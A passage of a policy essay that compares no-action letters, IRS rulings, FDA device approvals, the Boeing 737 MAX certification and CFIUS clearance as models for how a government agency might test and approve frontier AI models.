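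Published letters also help people who never asked for one. Lawyers can read how staff handled similar facts, and the CFTC requires each new applicant to cite the relevant earlier letters, including unfavourable ones. Since 2020 the agency has published the requests along with the letters whenever it grants relief, according to the CFTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about Publication of No-Action, Exemptive, or Interpretative Relief Letters*. But how much others can learn from these documents depends on how well staff explain their decisions. Staff explained in the 2014 PredictIt letter why a small non-profit market was acceptable, but they explained almost nothing when they withdrew the letter in 2022.

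In *Clarke* the CFTC warned that agencies would stop writing no-action letters if they had to defend them in court. That fear is reasonable, because staff can always decline to answer, but the CFTC's own staff kept writing letters after the ruling. In 2025 they excused individual prediction exchanges, including Electron Exchange, from certain reporting duties (Dechert, *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*). In May 2026 they issued a single position on swap reporting for event contracts generally (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *CFTC Staff Issues Uniform No-Action Position on Swap Reporting for Event Contracts*, 2026). It was still a promise from staff, but exchanges no longer had to ask for it one at a time.

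## Tax rulings: private letter rulings, Eaton and Apple

In a tax ruling, a tax authority explains in writing how the law applies to one taxpayer's facts, usually before the taxpayer acts. The taxpayer therefore learns whether they would be breaking the law, which a no-action letter can leave open. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reissues its rules on private letter rulings every year, including detailed rules on when a taxpayer can rely on one. The companies Eaton and Apple went to court over how much protection such documents give.

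### Asking the IRS

Suppose Harrow, an invented food company, wants to turn its bakeries into a separate company and give the new shares to its own shareholders. Nobody owes tax on the transfer if the deal meets the legal conditions, but otherwise Harrow and its shareholders could owe a lot. Harrow therefore asks for a private letter ruling under the procedure in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025), which covers requests from December 29, 2025.

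Harrow must send a complete statement of the facts, its business reasons for the deal and copies of the relevant contracts. The IRS also strongly encourages it to point out any law that goes against its position. A Harrow officer with personal knowledge of the facts must declare, under penalty of perjury, that the request contains all the relevant facts and that they are true. Most rulings cost $43,700, though a taxpayer with gross income below $400,000 pays $3,450. The IRS estimates that the paperwork takes 80 hours on average, twice the CFTC's estimate for its letters.

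Within 21 days of receiving the request, the responsible branch contacts Harrow. If possible, an official says which answer he or she will recommend and whether minor changes to the plan would produce a favourable ruling. These statements do not bind the IRS. Harrow then has a right to one conference, attended by someone with authority to sign the ruling, where officials explain their tentative decision and their reasons.

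If the office plans to rule against Harrow, an official tells the company, which then has ten days to withdraw its request. The office usually reports a withdrawal to the officials who would audit Harrow, and it may give them its views on the issue. But Harrow hears the objections and can respond before the office rules. Anthropic, by contrast, says it got 90 minutes' notice and no details before the government restricted Claude Fable 5.

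The IRS gives no oral rulings, and it doesn't answer letters that try to confirm what an official said in conversation. Under its procedure, a failure to answer such a letter is not a confirmation.

The IRS won't rule on hypothetical questions or compare alternative plans, and it ordinarily won't rule on issues that it is already auditing or fighting in court. It also refuses subjects that depend too heavily on disputed facts, many of which it lists in advance. It may refuse because it lacks staff, but it must then be consistent with other taxpayers who ask about the same issue. The lists change over time. In May 2026, for example, the IRS resumed ruling on single "significant issues" within spin-offs like Harrow's, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Will Restart ‘Significant-Issue’ Letter Rulings on Spin-Offs* (2026). An agency that tests AI models could similarly list the risks it can't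 yet judge, so that nobody mistakes its silence about them for approval.

### When the ruling protects Harrow

Suppose Harrow gets a favourable ruling and goes ahead. If the IRS later audits its tax return, the examiners must check that the return reflects the ruling, that Harrow described the controlling facts accurately and that it carried out the deal substantially as proposed. They must also check whether the law has changed. Examiners who think the ruling itself is wrong must refer it to the office that handles rulings before they take further action, so Harrow doesn't have to persuade each auditor that the ruling is right.

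A taxpayer "ordinarily may rely" on its own ruling. Harrow's shareholders may also rely on Harrow's ruling for tax questions directly related to the deal, but a competitor may not. The IRS can revoke or modify a ruling that was wrong or no longer matches its views, either by letter, by issuing a regulation or by publishing a new position. A new statute, a treaty or a Supreme Court decision can also end a ruling, but a proposed regulation has no effect on it.

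Harrow could owe a lot of tax if a revocation applies to a deal it has already completed. By default, a revocation applies to every tax year that the IRS can still reopen. But section 7805(b) of the tax code allows the agency to limit this, and the IRS has set out how it will normally do so.

| Situation | Does the revocation reach back? |
|---|---|
| The taxpayer misstated or omitted controlling facts, or the facts of the deal were materially different | Yes |
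| The controlling facts changed during a continuing activity | Yes |
| The taxpayer acted before it had the ruling | It may, because the taxpayer did not act in reliance on the ruling |
| The IRS changed its view of a proposed deal, the law stayed the same, and the taxpayer relied on the ruling in good faith and would be worse off | Generally no |
| The IRS changed its view of a continuing activity | Ordinarily no further than the date of revocation |

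The words "generally" and "ordinarily" leave the IRS some discretion. A taxpayer that wants more certainty can ask it for a closing agreement, a contract that is final unless someone shows fraud, malfeasance or misrepresentation of a material fact. The IRS signs one only if there is a good reason to settle the matter permanently.

Selling access to an AI model is a continuing activity, so the last row of the table fits it best. Like the fair-notice rule, the rule in that row would protect a developer only for what it had already done. A developer that wants to keep its model online after officials change their minds needs a promise that covers future conduct for a fixed term.

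### Published without names

The public can read private letter rulings under *Section 6110* of the Internal Revenue Code. The IRS releases new ones every Friday, and its *Written Determinations* page lists 78,635 documents, including some other kinds of written advice. Before publication, the agency removes names, addresses and identifying numbers. Under the IRS manual, staff must also replace exact dates with symbols if the dates could identify the taxpayer. Harrow can ask for further deletions if it gives a legal basis for each one, and it can ask the agency to delay publication until the deal is complete.

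The same section bars anyone from citing a letter ruling as precedent. This makes sense because officials base each letter on facts that one taxpayer supplied, and readers of the public version can't see all of them. If the IRS had to treat everyone else the same way, its staff would have to think through every case a letter might affect, and they would probably write far fewer letters. For general questions, the IRS publishes revenue rulings, which its staff may use as precedents.

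However, a rival planning an identical deal must pay for its own ruling and can't hold the IRS to Harrow's. Removing the name would also work badly for frontier AI models. There are so few developers that readers could often guess which one had applied, and a hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know exactly which version the officials examined.

### Fixing a price in advance

Large companies often buy goods from their foreign subsidiaries, which lets them move profits abroad. If an American company pays its subsidiary $100 million for parts that would cost $50 million on the open market, its US taxable income falls by $50 million, and the subsidiary earns that money in a country that may tax it less. US law lets the IRS recalculate the price as if the two companies were unrelated. But it is hard to work out what unrelated companies would have paid, so since 1990 the IRS has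 offered advance pricing agreements, in which it and the company agree beforehand on a method for setting the price.

Suppose an American toolmaker buys all its drills from its own factory in a low-tax country. The company and the IRS sign a five-year agreement that caps the factory's gross profit at 1.5 times its operating expenses, because independent factories earn about that much for similar work. In the first year, the factory spends $60 million making drills and $10 million on operating expenses, and it charges the parent company $80 million for the drills. Its gross profit is $20 million, or twice its operating expenses. The company must therefore cut the price to $75 million, which lowers the factory's gross profit to $15 million. The parent's US taxable income rises by $5 million, so the parent owes an extra $1.05 million at the 21% federal rate.

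The company files a report every year showing that it has followed the method. The agreement also lists *critical assumptions*, the facts on which it depends. One might be that the factory only makes drills that the parent has designed. If the factory starts designing drills in the third year, it is doing more valuable work, and the limit of 1.5 may be too low. The company must report the change, and the IRS may then revise or cancel the agreement. But the IRS can't change the limit before the five years end just because its officials regret accepting it.

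These agreements are slow and expensive to negotiate. The fee alone is $121,600 for a new one and $65,900 for a renewal. An agreement with only the IRS doesn't bind the other country's tax authority, which may want the factory to report a higher profit. To avoid being taxed twice on the same profit, a company can ask for an agreement that includes both governments.

### *Eaton*: who has to prove the grounds for cancelling?

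Eaton, an Ohio manufacturer, bought circuit breakers and similar products from its own plants in Puerto Rico and the Dominican Republic. It signed one pricing agreement in 2004, after eighteen months of investigation and negotiation, and another in 2006, after two more years. The two agreements covered 2001 to 2010.

Eaton used a multiplier to convert the agreed prices into figures for its accounts, but accidentally calculated the multiplier with the wrong denominator. As a result, its tax returns overstated the price of the products by about 5% and understated its US tax. Eaton found the mistake after two new managers began going through the records. It told the IRS in April 2010 and had filed corrected returns by October. In December 2011 the IRS nevertheless cancelled the agreements for 2005 and 2006. It then demanded about $75 million in tax and $52 million in penalties.

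Under the agreements, the IRS "may cancel" for certain reasons, including a mistake about a material fact. The IRS argued that this wording gave it discretion, and that Eaton had to prove the agency had abused that discretion. The Tax Court accepted this argument in 2013. But in 2017, after a trial, it rejected all 17 of the agency's grounds for cancelling and decided that Eaton had met this demanding test.

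The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit went further and put the burden of proof on the IRS. In *Eaton Corporation and Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Judge Nalbandian (2022) wrote for the court that the agreements were contracts, and that someone who wants to escape a contract must prove that an exception applies. The word "may" let the IRS decide whether to cancel once a listed ground existed, but did not give it the final say on whether the ground existed.

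The court then found that the IRS had not proved its case. A fact was material if knowing it would have led the IRS to sign a significantly different agreement, or none, and nobody could have known in 2004 that Eaton would later make an arithmetic mistake. The IRS also complained that Eaton had not disclosed the multiplier, but Eaton had explained it during an audit, and a member of the audit team later helped negotiate the second agreement. The IRS might have been able to cancel if Eaton had secretly switched to another pricing method while reporting that it used the agreed one.

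The IRS was reasonably concerned, because a company knows far more about its own accounts than an auditor does, and Eaton had wrongly vouched for its tax returns in its annual reports. But Eaton had reported and corrected its mistake, so the IRS did not need to cancel the agreements to collect the right amount of tax. The burden of proof did not affect who won, since Eaton had already won in the Tax Court while carrying it, but it would matter more in a closer case. The court also noted that the two sides could have included a rule more favourable to the government in the agreements, and the IRS has since replaced the procedures that governed them.

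Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of June 30, 2026 left the government much freer, because it neither set criteria for restricting Fable 5 again nor assigned the burden of proving that circumstances had changed. Officials could still borrow the idea of critical assumptions by naming the facts that a favourable decision on an AI model depends on, although the letter was not a pricing agreement and a court might well not treat it as a contract. A quick way to settle disputes would be just as important, because Eaton waited more than ten years after the cancellation for the appeals court's ruling.

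### Apple had an answer from Ireland

Apple's dispute, unlike Eaton's, was with an authority that had promised the company nothing. In 1991 and 2007, Ireland issued tax rulings to two Apple companies that were incorporated there but not tax resident. The rulings approved the companies' methods for calculating how much profit their Irish branches had to report. Under these methods, profits from the use of Apple's intellectual property largely escaped Irish tax.

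In 2016 the European Commission, which polices subsidies by EU governments, decided that the rulings had given Apple unlawful state aid and ordered Ireland to recover an estimated €13 billion plus interest. The Commission said the rulings had reduced Apple's tax burden to as little as 0.005% in 2014, according to Foo, in *Apple must pay Ireland €13bn in unpaid taxes, EU’s top court rules*. Ireland went to court alongside Apple to avoid collecting the money. They won in the EU's General Court in 2020 but lost in a final ruling in September 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Tax rulings* (2024). Ireland then prepared to collect about €14.1 billion, including interest, from an account that had held the money for years, according to Anderson, Baeten and colleagues (2024), in *Your Homework Will Be Graded*.

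The Court of Justice agreed with the Commission that the intellectual property profits belonged to the Irish branches. To divide the profits, Ireland should have compared the branches' work with that of the two companies' own head offices, not that of Apple's American parent company. Eubelius' *The Apple judgment* (2024) notes that EU countries remain free to define taxable income. Apple lost because Ireland's rulings had misapplied Irish law in Apple's favour.

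Apple and Ireland had also argued that recovery would violate the principles of legal certainty and legitimate expectations, which protect people who rely on official assurances. The Commission rejected this argument in its 2016 decision, according to KPMG's *Euro Tax Flash* (2016). *Navigating the Tension Between Recovery Obligations and the Principle of Legitimate* (2026) explains that in state-aid cases the assurance must be precise, unconditional and consistent, and must come from an EU institution. Neither a national ruling nor years of inaction by the Commission is enough.

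This is hard on companies, since the national tax office is the obvious place to ask about national tax, and in 1991 few advisers would have seen a tax ruling as a possible subsidy. But EU countries must notify the Commission of new aid before granting it. If a national tax office could waive that requirement in a ruling, any government could subsidise a favoured company and then cite the company's reliance on the ruling as a reason not to recover the money.

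The Commission faces a stricter standard when it has taken a position itself. In June 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had violated the principles of legal certainty and legitimate expectations in a case about a Spanish tax break for companies buying shares abroad. According to Lexxion's *The Principles of Legal Certainty and Protection of Legitimate Expectations*, the Commission can't in practice reopen a state-aid case if the measure has not changed.

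A developer with a favourable letter from CAISI would be in a similar position to Apple, because the NSA and Commerce's export-control bureau would have promised nothing. Even if the letter were careful, correct about the tests and signed by the right CAISI official, the developer could still lose its product. Before relying on the letter, the developer would need to know who else could restrict the model and whether they had agreed to respect CAISI's decision. Such an agreement should be easier to arrange in Washington than between Ireland and the Commission, since most of the agencies involved answer to one president. The US government already issues foreign-investment clearances that bind the whole executive branch.

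### Do secret rulings become favours?

Europeans often call rulings like Apple's "sweetheart deals", as Schickler (2024) does in *Apple, Ireland lose €13bn sweetheart tax deal case* when describing the arrangements the Commission was attacking. The Court of Justice did not have to decide whether Irish officials meant to do Apple a favour, because state-aid law concerns the effect of a measure. But officials may want to please a large employer, and a private ruling makes favouritism easier to hide, since competitors can't object to a ruling they have never seen.

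American law deals with part of this problem by making letter rulings public. If an outsider contacts the IRS about a ruling before it is issued, a federal regulation (*26 CFR 301.6110-4*) also requires the agency to note the contact and its date on the published copy. A similar rule for AI decisions could have put Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy's call to the Treasury secretary about Fable 5 on the public record from the start.

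Foreign governments provide another check, because tax treaties allow the IRS to share letter rulings with them. Applicants with related companies abroad must say whether their request involves matters such as transfer pricing or a preferential tax regime. A foreign tax authority can therefore find out about a generous ruling even if the public can't identify the company.

However, the publication rule does not cover advance pricing agreements or closing agreements, so the public can't read some of the firmest promises the IRS makes. Much of what outsiders know about Eaton's agreements came out only because the company went to court. The secrecy has a good reason, since a pricing agreement can reveal a company's costs and profit margins, but it leaves outsiders little chance of noticing if one manufacturer gets easier terms than another.

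Even the published letters give an incomplete picture, because applicants can withdraw their requests when they learn that the IRS will rule against them. Someone who read all the letters would probably conclude that the IRS agrees with taxpayers more often than it does. An AI testing agency that allowed withdrawals could prevent a similar misunderstanding by publishing how many developers had withdrawn, without naming them.

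## Approval documents: medical devices and the Boeing 737 MAX

A company can't sell a new heart valve in the United States without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whereas Harrow could spin off its bakeries without a tax ruling. Officials who give permission have to record which product they examined, what people may use it for and which changes need another review. The FDA has a quick procedure and a thorough one for medical devices, and the Supreme Court has treated their results very differently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a long and detailed procedure for the Boeing 737 MAX, but some of its evaluators didn't know how an important part of the plane worked.

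### Clearance and approval

Before 1976, companies could introduce new medical devices without federal permission. Then doctors linked the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device launched in 1970, to serious infections and several deaths. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sort devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and replacement heart valves in Class III.

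Class III devices normally need *premarket approval*. The FDA examines the design, the manufacturing process and the proposed label, and approves the device only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. It weighs benefits against risks, so an approved device can still be dangerous. Under a special humanitarian procedure, the agency approved a heart pump for children although fewer than half of those using it survived, according to a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw.

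The quicker route is *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the law. The company tries to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Congress allowed this partly because devices from before 1976 could stay on the market without approval, and their makers would have had a monopoly while newcomers waited to be approved. Most new devices now take this route. In 2005 the FDA authorised 3,148 devices through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to 32.

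When a company seeks clearance for a blood-pressure monitor and the FDA agrees that it is equivalent to an older one, the agency sends a letter naming the device and attaches the *indications for use*, which state what the device is for and which patients it suits. If they cover only adults at home, the company can't sell the monitor for newborns in hospital. The company can also supply a summary for the public. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Establishment Registration and Device Listing for Manufacturers and Initial Importers of Devices* defines this summary as the safety and effectiveness information that could support a finding of equivalence.

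The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires the company to notify the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, such as a new material or energy source, or a major change in the intended use. But the company first judges whether a change is significant, so the FDA may not hear about one the company considers minor.

Premarket approval places stricter limits on the company. The FDA judges the device under the conditions of use on its label, publishes a summary of the evidence and can restrict how the company sells the device. After approval, the company needs permission for any change to the design, manufacturing or label that would affect safety or effectiveness. It must also report relevant new studies and any deaths or serious injuries the device may have caused. The FDA can withdraw approval based on new data or information it already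 had, and must do so if it finds the device unsafe when used as labelled.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the FDA decides | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | There is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Average review time, in 1987 figures | 20 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Which changes need another review | Those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and major changes of use | Any that would affect safety or effectiveness |
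| Can the company advertise FDA approval? | No | Yes |
| Can injured patients sue over the design? | Usually | Usually not |

When the FDA can't approve a device as proposed, it may send an "approvable letter" listing the information or conditions it would need to approve the device. A "not approvable" letter gives the reasons for refusing and, where practical, what the company could do to address them. A similar letter could have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when officials rejected its first changes to Claude Fable 5.

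### Why companies can't call a cleared device "approved"

A company with 510(k) clearance may sell its device but may not suggest that the FDA has approved it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". Giving the opposite impression is misbranding, which is illegal. Makers of devices with premarket approval used to face a similar ban, but Congress lifted it in 1997, according to the FDA.

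The distinction matters because a device judged equivalent to a risky or ineffective older one may be risky or ineffective too. A patient who read "FDA approved" on the box would reasonably think officials had checked whether the device was safe, when they might only have compared it with a device from before 1976.

An AI testing agency could easily create the same misunderstanding. Suppose it finds that Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, is no more dangerous than models already on sale. Anthropic defended Fable 5 in a similar way. The finding would be useful, but those existing models might themselves be dangerous. And if each new model only had to be roughly as safe as the last, the risk could grow a little with every release without anyone deciding how much was acceptable.

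The agency could therefore forbid Larkfield, Heron's developer, from advertising the finding as government approval. Officials would also have to be careful how they describe the finding, because a rule for companies would not have stopped Commerce Secretary Lutnick from using the word "approve" in his post about Fable 5.

### When can an injured patient sue?

The difference between the two procedures also affects what happens after an accident. In November 1982 the FDA cleared Medtronic's pacemaker lead, a wire that carries electrical signals to the heart. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Three years later her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. She and her husband sued Medtronic for negligence under Florida law.

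Medtronic relied on a clause in the 1976 law that prevents states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. It argued that the FDA's clearance amounted to a federal requirement for the design, so a Florida court could not demand a safer one. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) and let the Lohrs' design claim go ahead. The FDA had never formally reviewed the lead's safety, and had told Medtronic in its letter that clearance was not official approval. The clearance only let Medtronic sell the lead on the same terms as older devices, and did not require any particular design.

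Twelve years later, Medtronic won a similar argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. During heart surgery in 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter burst when a doctor inflated it in Charles Riegel's artery. Riegel went on life support and needed an emergency bypass. This catheter had premarket approval, and the FDA had approved two later changes to its label. The Court ruled 8–1 that the 1976 law barred Riegel's claims about the catheter's safety and effectiveness. Premarket approval meant that the FDA had reviewed the catheter itself and that Medtronic had to make it almost exactly as its application described.

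Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, argued that a jury sees the person a device has hurt but not the patients it has helped, so the jury may demand a design that is safer but less effective. Justice Ginsburg dissented because she found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to leave injured patients without a remedy. Her objection is strong, because the FDA can make mistakes and its approval does not compensate the people who are hurt. But the majority's reading of the clause was more straightforward, and it still allowed some lawsuits. Under *Lohr*, patients can sue if a company broke a state duty that matches a federal one, for example by making a device differently from the approved design.

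The file also matters when the FDA has done its job well. The catheter's label said doctors should not use it in badly diseased and calcified arteries like Riegel's, or inflate it beyond eight atmospheres. His doctor inflated it to ten atmospheres five times. The Court did not decide the case on this point, but anyone can compare the operation with the label and see that the doctor went beyond what the FDA had approved.

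If a hospital sued Larkfield over an attack carried out with Heron, Larkfield could not rely on *Riegel* just because a government agency had tested the model. In the device cases, Congress had passed a law limiting state requirements, and the Court asked how much the FDA had decided. Heron's testers have made no such decision if they report only its scores, or find only that it resembles other models. Congress could still protect Larkfield from lawsuits, but that protection would be hard to justify unless officials had first examined Heron's safety in depth.

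### Agreeing on changes in advance

The rules on changes work badly for software that a company keeps improving. If every significant update needs a new FDA submission, the company may put off a useful improvement, or combine several, which makes each one harder to check. The FDA therefore lets makers of AI-enabled devices submit a *predetermined change control plan*. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make the planned changes later without a new submission for each one. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to both 510(k) clearance and premarket approval.

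Suppose a company has software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It expects hospitals to buy new scanners and wants to retrain the software on their images. Its plan would have three parts:

1. **Planned changes.** The company will retrain the software on images from two more brands of scanner. The software will still look only for collapsed lungs, in the same kinds of patients.
2. **Test protocol.** The company will test each new version on 2,000 images from hospitals that did not supply any training images. The software must catch at least 95% of collapsed lungs on the old scanners and at least 95% on the new ones. If it fails either test, the company will keep the previous version in use.
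3. **Impact assessment.** Retraining may help with images from the new scanners but make the software worse on the old ones. The company explains this risk, and why testing the scanners separately should reveal it.

Suppose a retrained version catches 98% of collapsed lungs on the new scanners but only 93% on the old ones. If each type supplies half the cases, the average is 95.5%. A protocol that checked only the average would let the company release this version, but this plan doesn't. A version that passes can go to hospitals without another submission. But if the company wants the software to look for tumours too, it has to go back to the FDA, because the agency hasn't considered that use.

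The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, so a company could propose a plan in another form. Whatever its form, the FDA reviews the plan before authorising the device. The company then knows which updates it can make, and officials don't have to examine the same kind of change repeatedly.

Upstart might have kept its no-action letter longer with a plan like this, if it could have described its new variables and tests beforehand. Larkfield could use one to repair Heron's safeguards quickly. For example, the agency could let Larkfield update a classifier to block a new jailbreak if it first repeated an agreed set of attacks and the updated classifier stopped at least as many as the old one. Retraining Heron itself would be much harder to approve in advance, because Larkfield can't reliably predict what the new version will be able to do.

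### How Boeing widened MCAS

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 as a more fuel-efficient version of its 737. Its larger engines meant that the nose tended to rise in a high-speed wind-up turn, a sharp corkscrew that passengers would not normally experience. The FAA could have refused to certify the plane for this, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

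Two separate groups at the FAA had to make decisions about the 737 MAX. One judged whether it met aircraft safety standards. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the previous 737 would need. "Level B" training takes a few hours on a computer or tablet, whereas "Level D" generally requires a full-flight simulator. Boeing wanted the MAX to require no more than Level B training, because airlines would then save a lot of money by choosing it.

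In June 2015, Boeing employees told the evaluation group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn. This matched the original design. But Boeing later widened the range of speeds at which MCAS could activate from about 60–80% of the speed of sound to about 20–80%, which covered almost all normal flight, including the time around take-off and landing. Boeing made the change because the plane had handled unacceptably when close to a stall at low speed, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

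Boeing told the FAA staff judging the plane's safety about the change but did not tell the evaluation group, according to a statement of facts that Boeing accepted in its 2021 agreement with the Justice Department. On August 16, 2016, the group provisionally chose Level B, still believing that MCAS was for extreme turns. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, who led the team responsible for informing the group, told colleagues that the group's approval was provisional, "assuming no significant systems changes to the airplane".

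### How the documents came to leave it out

On November 15, 2016, the chief technical pilot was flying the MAX in a simulator when he noticed MCAS working at low speed. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. They could still have corrected the mistake then.

Two days later the evaluation group sent them a draft of its report on the plane. The chief technical pilot proposed deleting a reference to MCAS and wrote, "We agreed not to reference MCAS since it's ..." In January 2017 he emailed the group a reminder, which appears in the Justice Department's *Criminal Information* (2021), the formal charge against Boeing. The group had agreed to leave MCAS out when it thought the system worked only in extreme turns, and nobody told the group that this was no longer true.

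The evaluation group published its report on July 5, 2017. The report required no more than Level B training and did not mention MCAS, and neither did airlines' manuals and training materials. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The group learned only after this crash that MCAS could activate at low speed. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. MCAS had activated on both flights. The US government grounded the plane three days after the second crash.

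In the 2021 agreement, Boeing accepted responsibility for a conspiracy to defraud the evaluation group and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. It blamed the intentional failure to inform the group on two former employees, according to Inside Defense. But a jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, so the agreement shows what Boeing admitted but is weaker evidence that he was guilty.

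The case against the company lasted much longer. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate fraud-prevention programme, and a judge then rejected a proposed guilty plea. Fortune (2025) reported that the two sides made a new deal in May 2025, under which Boeing would pay and invest more than $1.1 billion. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, a judge dismissed the charge that November. Some of the victims' families who had opposed the dismissal went to an appeals court.

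### The wider problems in the file

The failures went beyond two employees' silence. In the 2019 technical review, led by the former US air-safety official Christopher Hart, specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans and some of its safety documents to describe the wider role of MCAS. Many of these documents were revised from those for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was spread across several of them. FAA specialists could not have learned key details from the documents, such as which signals MCAS used and how far it could move the tail.

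This seems to conflict with Boeing's statement that it had told the FAA's safety staff about the expansion, but both accounts may be right. Boeing could have told some staff in briefings. The reviewers could not check this because they had no access to what was said in them. If so, what an official knew about MCAS would have depended on attending the right meeting, and people who joined the project later would have had little chance of finding out.

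The reviewers were also told that the authorities had agreed to leave a safety assessment of the whole aircraft out of a certification plan. The only record they could find of this agreement was that officials had accepted the plan without the assessment. The public record on Fable 5 has a similar gap.

The manuals were another weak point. Under FAA regulations, the flight manual that the agency approves should contain every procedure pilots need in normal flight and emergencies. But FAA guidance let Boeing put most of these procedures in a separate operating manual, which Boeing could change without the agency's approval. MCAS was also removed from the draft operating manual during certification. The approved manual was therefore a poor guide to what pilots would know.

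The FAA had few people to notice these problems. It lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, and Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept the safety documents about MCAS for its own review but later handed them to Boeing's unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

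### What a better record could have prevented

The evaluation group could have attached a short statement to its provisional decision in August 2016: "MCAS activates only in high-speed wind-up turns, at 60–80% of the speed of sound. Boeing will tell us before changing this." If the FAA had also sent this statement to its safety staff, anyone there who knew about the expansion of MCAS could have seen that the statement was wrong. A precise speed range would also have worked better than the condition that Boeing make "no significant systems changes", because nobody would have had to decide whether the change was significant.

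The statement would also have made it harder to remove MCAS from the report. The chief technical pilot could describe MCAS as "outside normal operating envelope" without mentioning a speed. If the file had given a specific speed, he would have had to correct it or knowingly leave it wrong. This might not have changed his mind, but investigators could have established much more easily what the group had believed and who knew it was wrong.

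However, even with a precise record, regulators can approve a dangerous plane if they and the manufacturer share a bad assumption. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond properly within four seconds if the MCAS software went wrong. At 0.27 degrees a second, the software would have moved the tail only about 1.1 degrees by then, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A pilot who took eight seconds would face twice as much movement. FAA guidance for test flights used similar reaction times, but the reviewers found no studies to support them, and NASA research had found that airline pilots often took much longer. The design also relied on a single sensor to measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air, which the FAA (2022) put first in its list of safety issues with the MAX.

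A record also cannot reveal a change that the applicant hides. AI testers have one advantage over the evaluation group, because they can run Heron themselves instead of relying on Larkfield's description. But they can test only the copy that Larkfield gives them. If Larkfield later weakened a safeguard in the public version, its own engineers would know long before the agency did.

Those engineers therefore need a way to reach officials without going through the people who want the approval. At Boeing, an employee doing certification work for the FAA generally had to try to settle a problem inside the company first. Staff could contact the agency directly about some technical questions, but then had to give Boeing's unit a summary of the conversation. The reviewers recommended that staff be able to contact the agency directly without fear of punishment. Under the same rule, an engineer at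 Larkfield who noticed a mistake in the description of Heron could tell the testers, even if the manager handling the release wanted to leave it uncorrected.

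## Foreign-investment clearance: a mostly voluntary filing with a binding answer

Two groups at the FAA judged the 737 MAX from different descriptions of the plane. When a foreign company wants to buy an American business, several agencies may have a view of the risk, but the companies get a single answer from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The Treasury chairs the Committee, whose other members include the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security.

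CFIUS is the closest existing match for AI testing. It considers only national security, some of its evidence is classified, and companies can usually choose whether to file. But a company that files and is cleared gets a written answer that limits what the Committee and even the President can do later.

### Two ways to file

Suppose Solvik, an invented Norwegian company, wants to buy a Texas firm whose software schedules aircraft repairs, including some for the US Air Force. The two companies can jointly file either a full notice or a short declaration. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) describes the declaration as a streamlined option for deals that raise fewer security questions.

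Filing is mandatory, at least 30 days before closing, if the deal involves certain critical technologies or gives a buyer with substantial foreign-government ownership a large stake in a sensitive business. Of the 140 declarations CFIUS counted in its annual report for 2025, 51 were mandatory.

After accepting a declaration, the Committee has 30 days to give one of four answers, which FindLaw's *Committee actions* sets out.

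| Answer | Declarations in 2025 | Effect on the companies |
|---|---|---|
| The Committee has concluded all action | 92 | They can close the deal with protection from a later review |
| The Committee asks for a full notice | 36 | No protection yet |
| The Committee is "not able to conclude action" | 11 | No protection, but they may file a notice to seek it |
| The Committee starts its own review | 0 | No protection yet |

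The companies withdrew the remaining declaration.

The third answer leaves Solvik without protection, much as if it had never filed, but Solvik would know where it stood. It could close the deal and accept the risk, or spend more time and money on a notice. Even companies that had to file may close their deals after getting this answer, according to the regulation on CustomsMobile. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic had no such answer before it launched Claude Fable 5.

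An agency could overuse this answer to avoid difficult decisions. In 2018, when companies could file declarations for only a limited range of deals, the Committee gave this answer to 12 of the 20 that filed. By 2025 the share had fallen to 8%, so officials can evidently reach a conclusion on most short filings.

### The longer clock

A notice contains much more information. Solvik would normally send a draft first. If it accepts that the deal falls within the Committee's authority, officials have ten business days to comment, according to FindLaw's *Procedures for notices*. In 2025 they took 5.35 on average. Once they accept the final version, the case can go through three stages:

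1. **Review.** The Committee has up to 45 days to decide whether the deal raises security concerns that it needs to investigate.
2. **Investigation.** The Committee can take up to 45 more days, and another 15 in extraordinary circumstances.
3. **President.** If the Committee refers the deal to the President, he has 15 days to decide whether to block it and must announce his decision.

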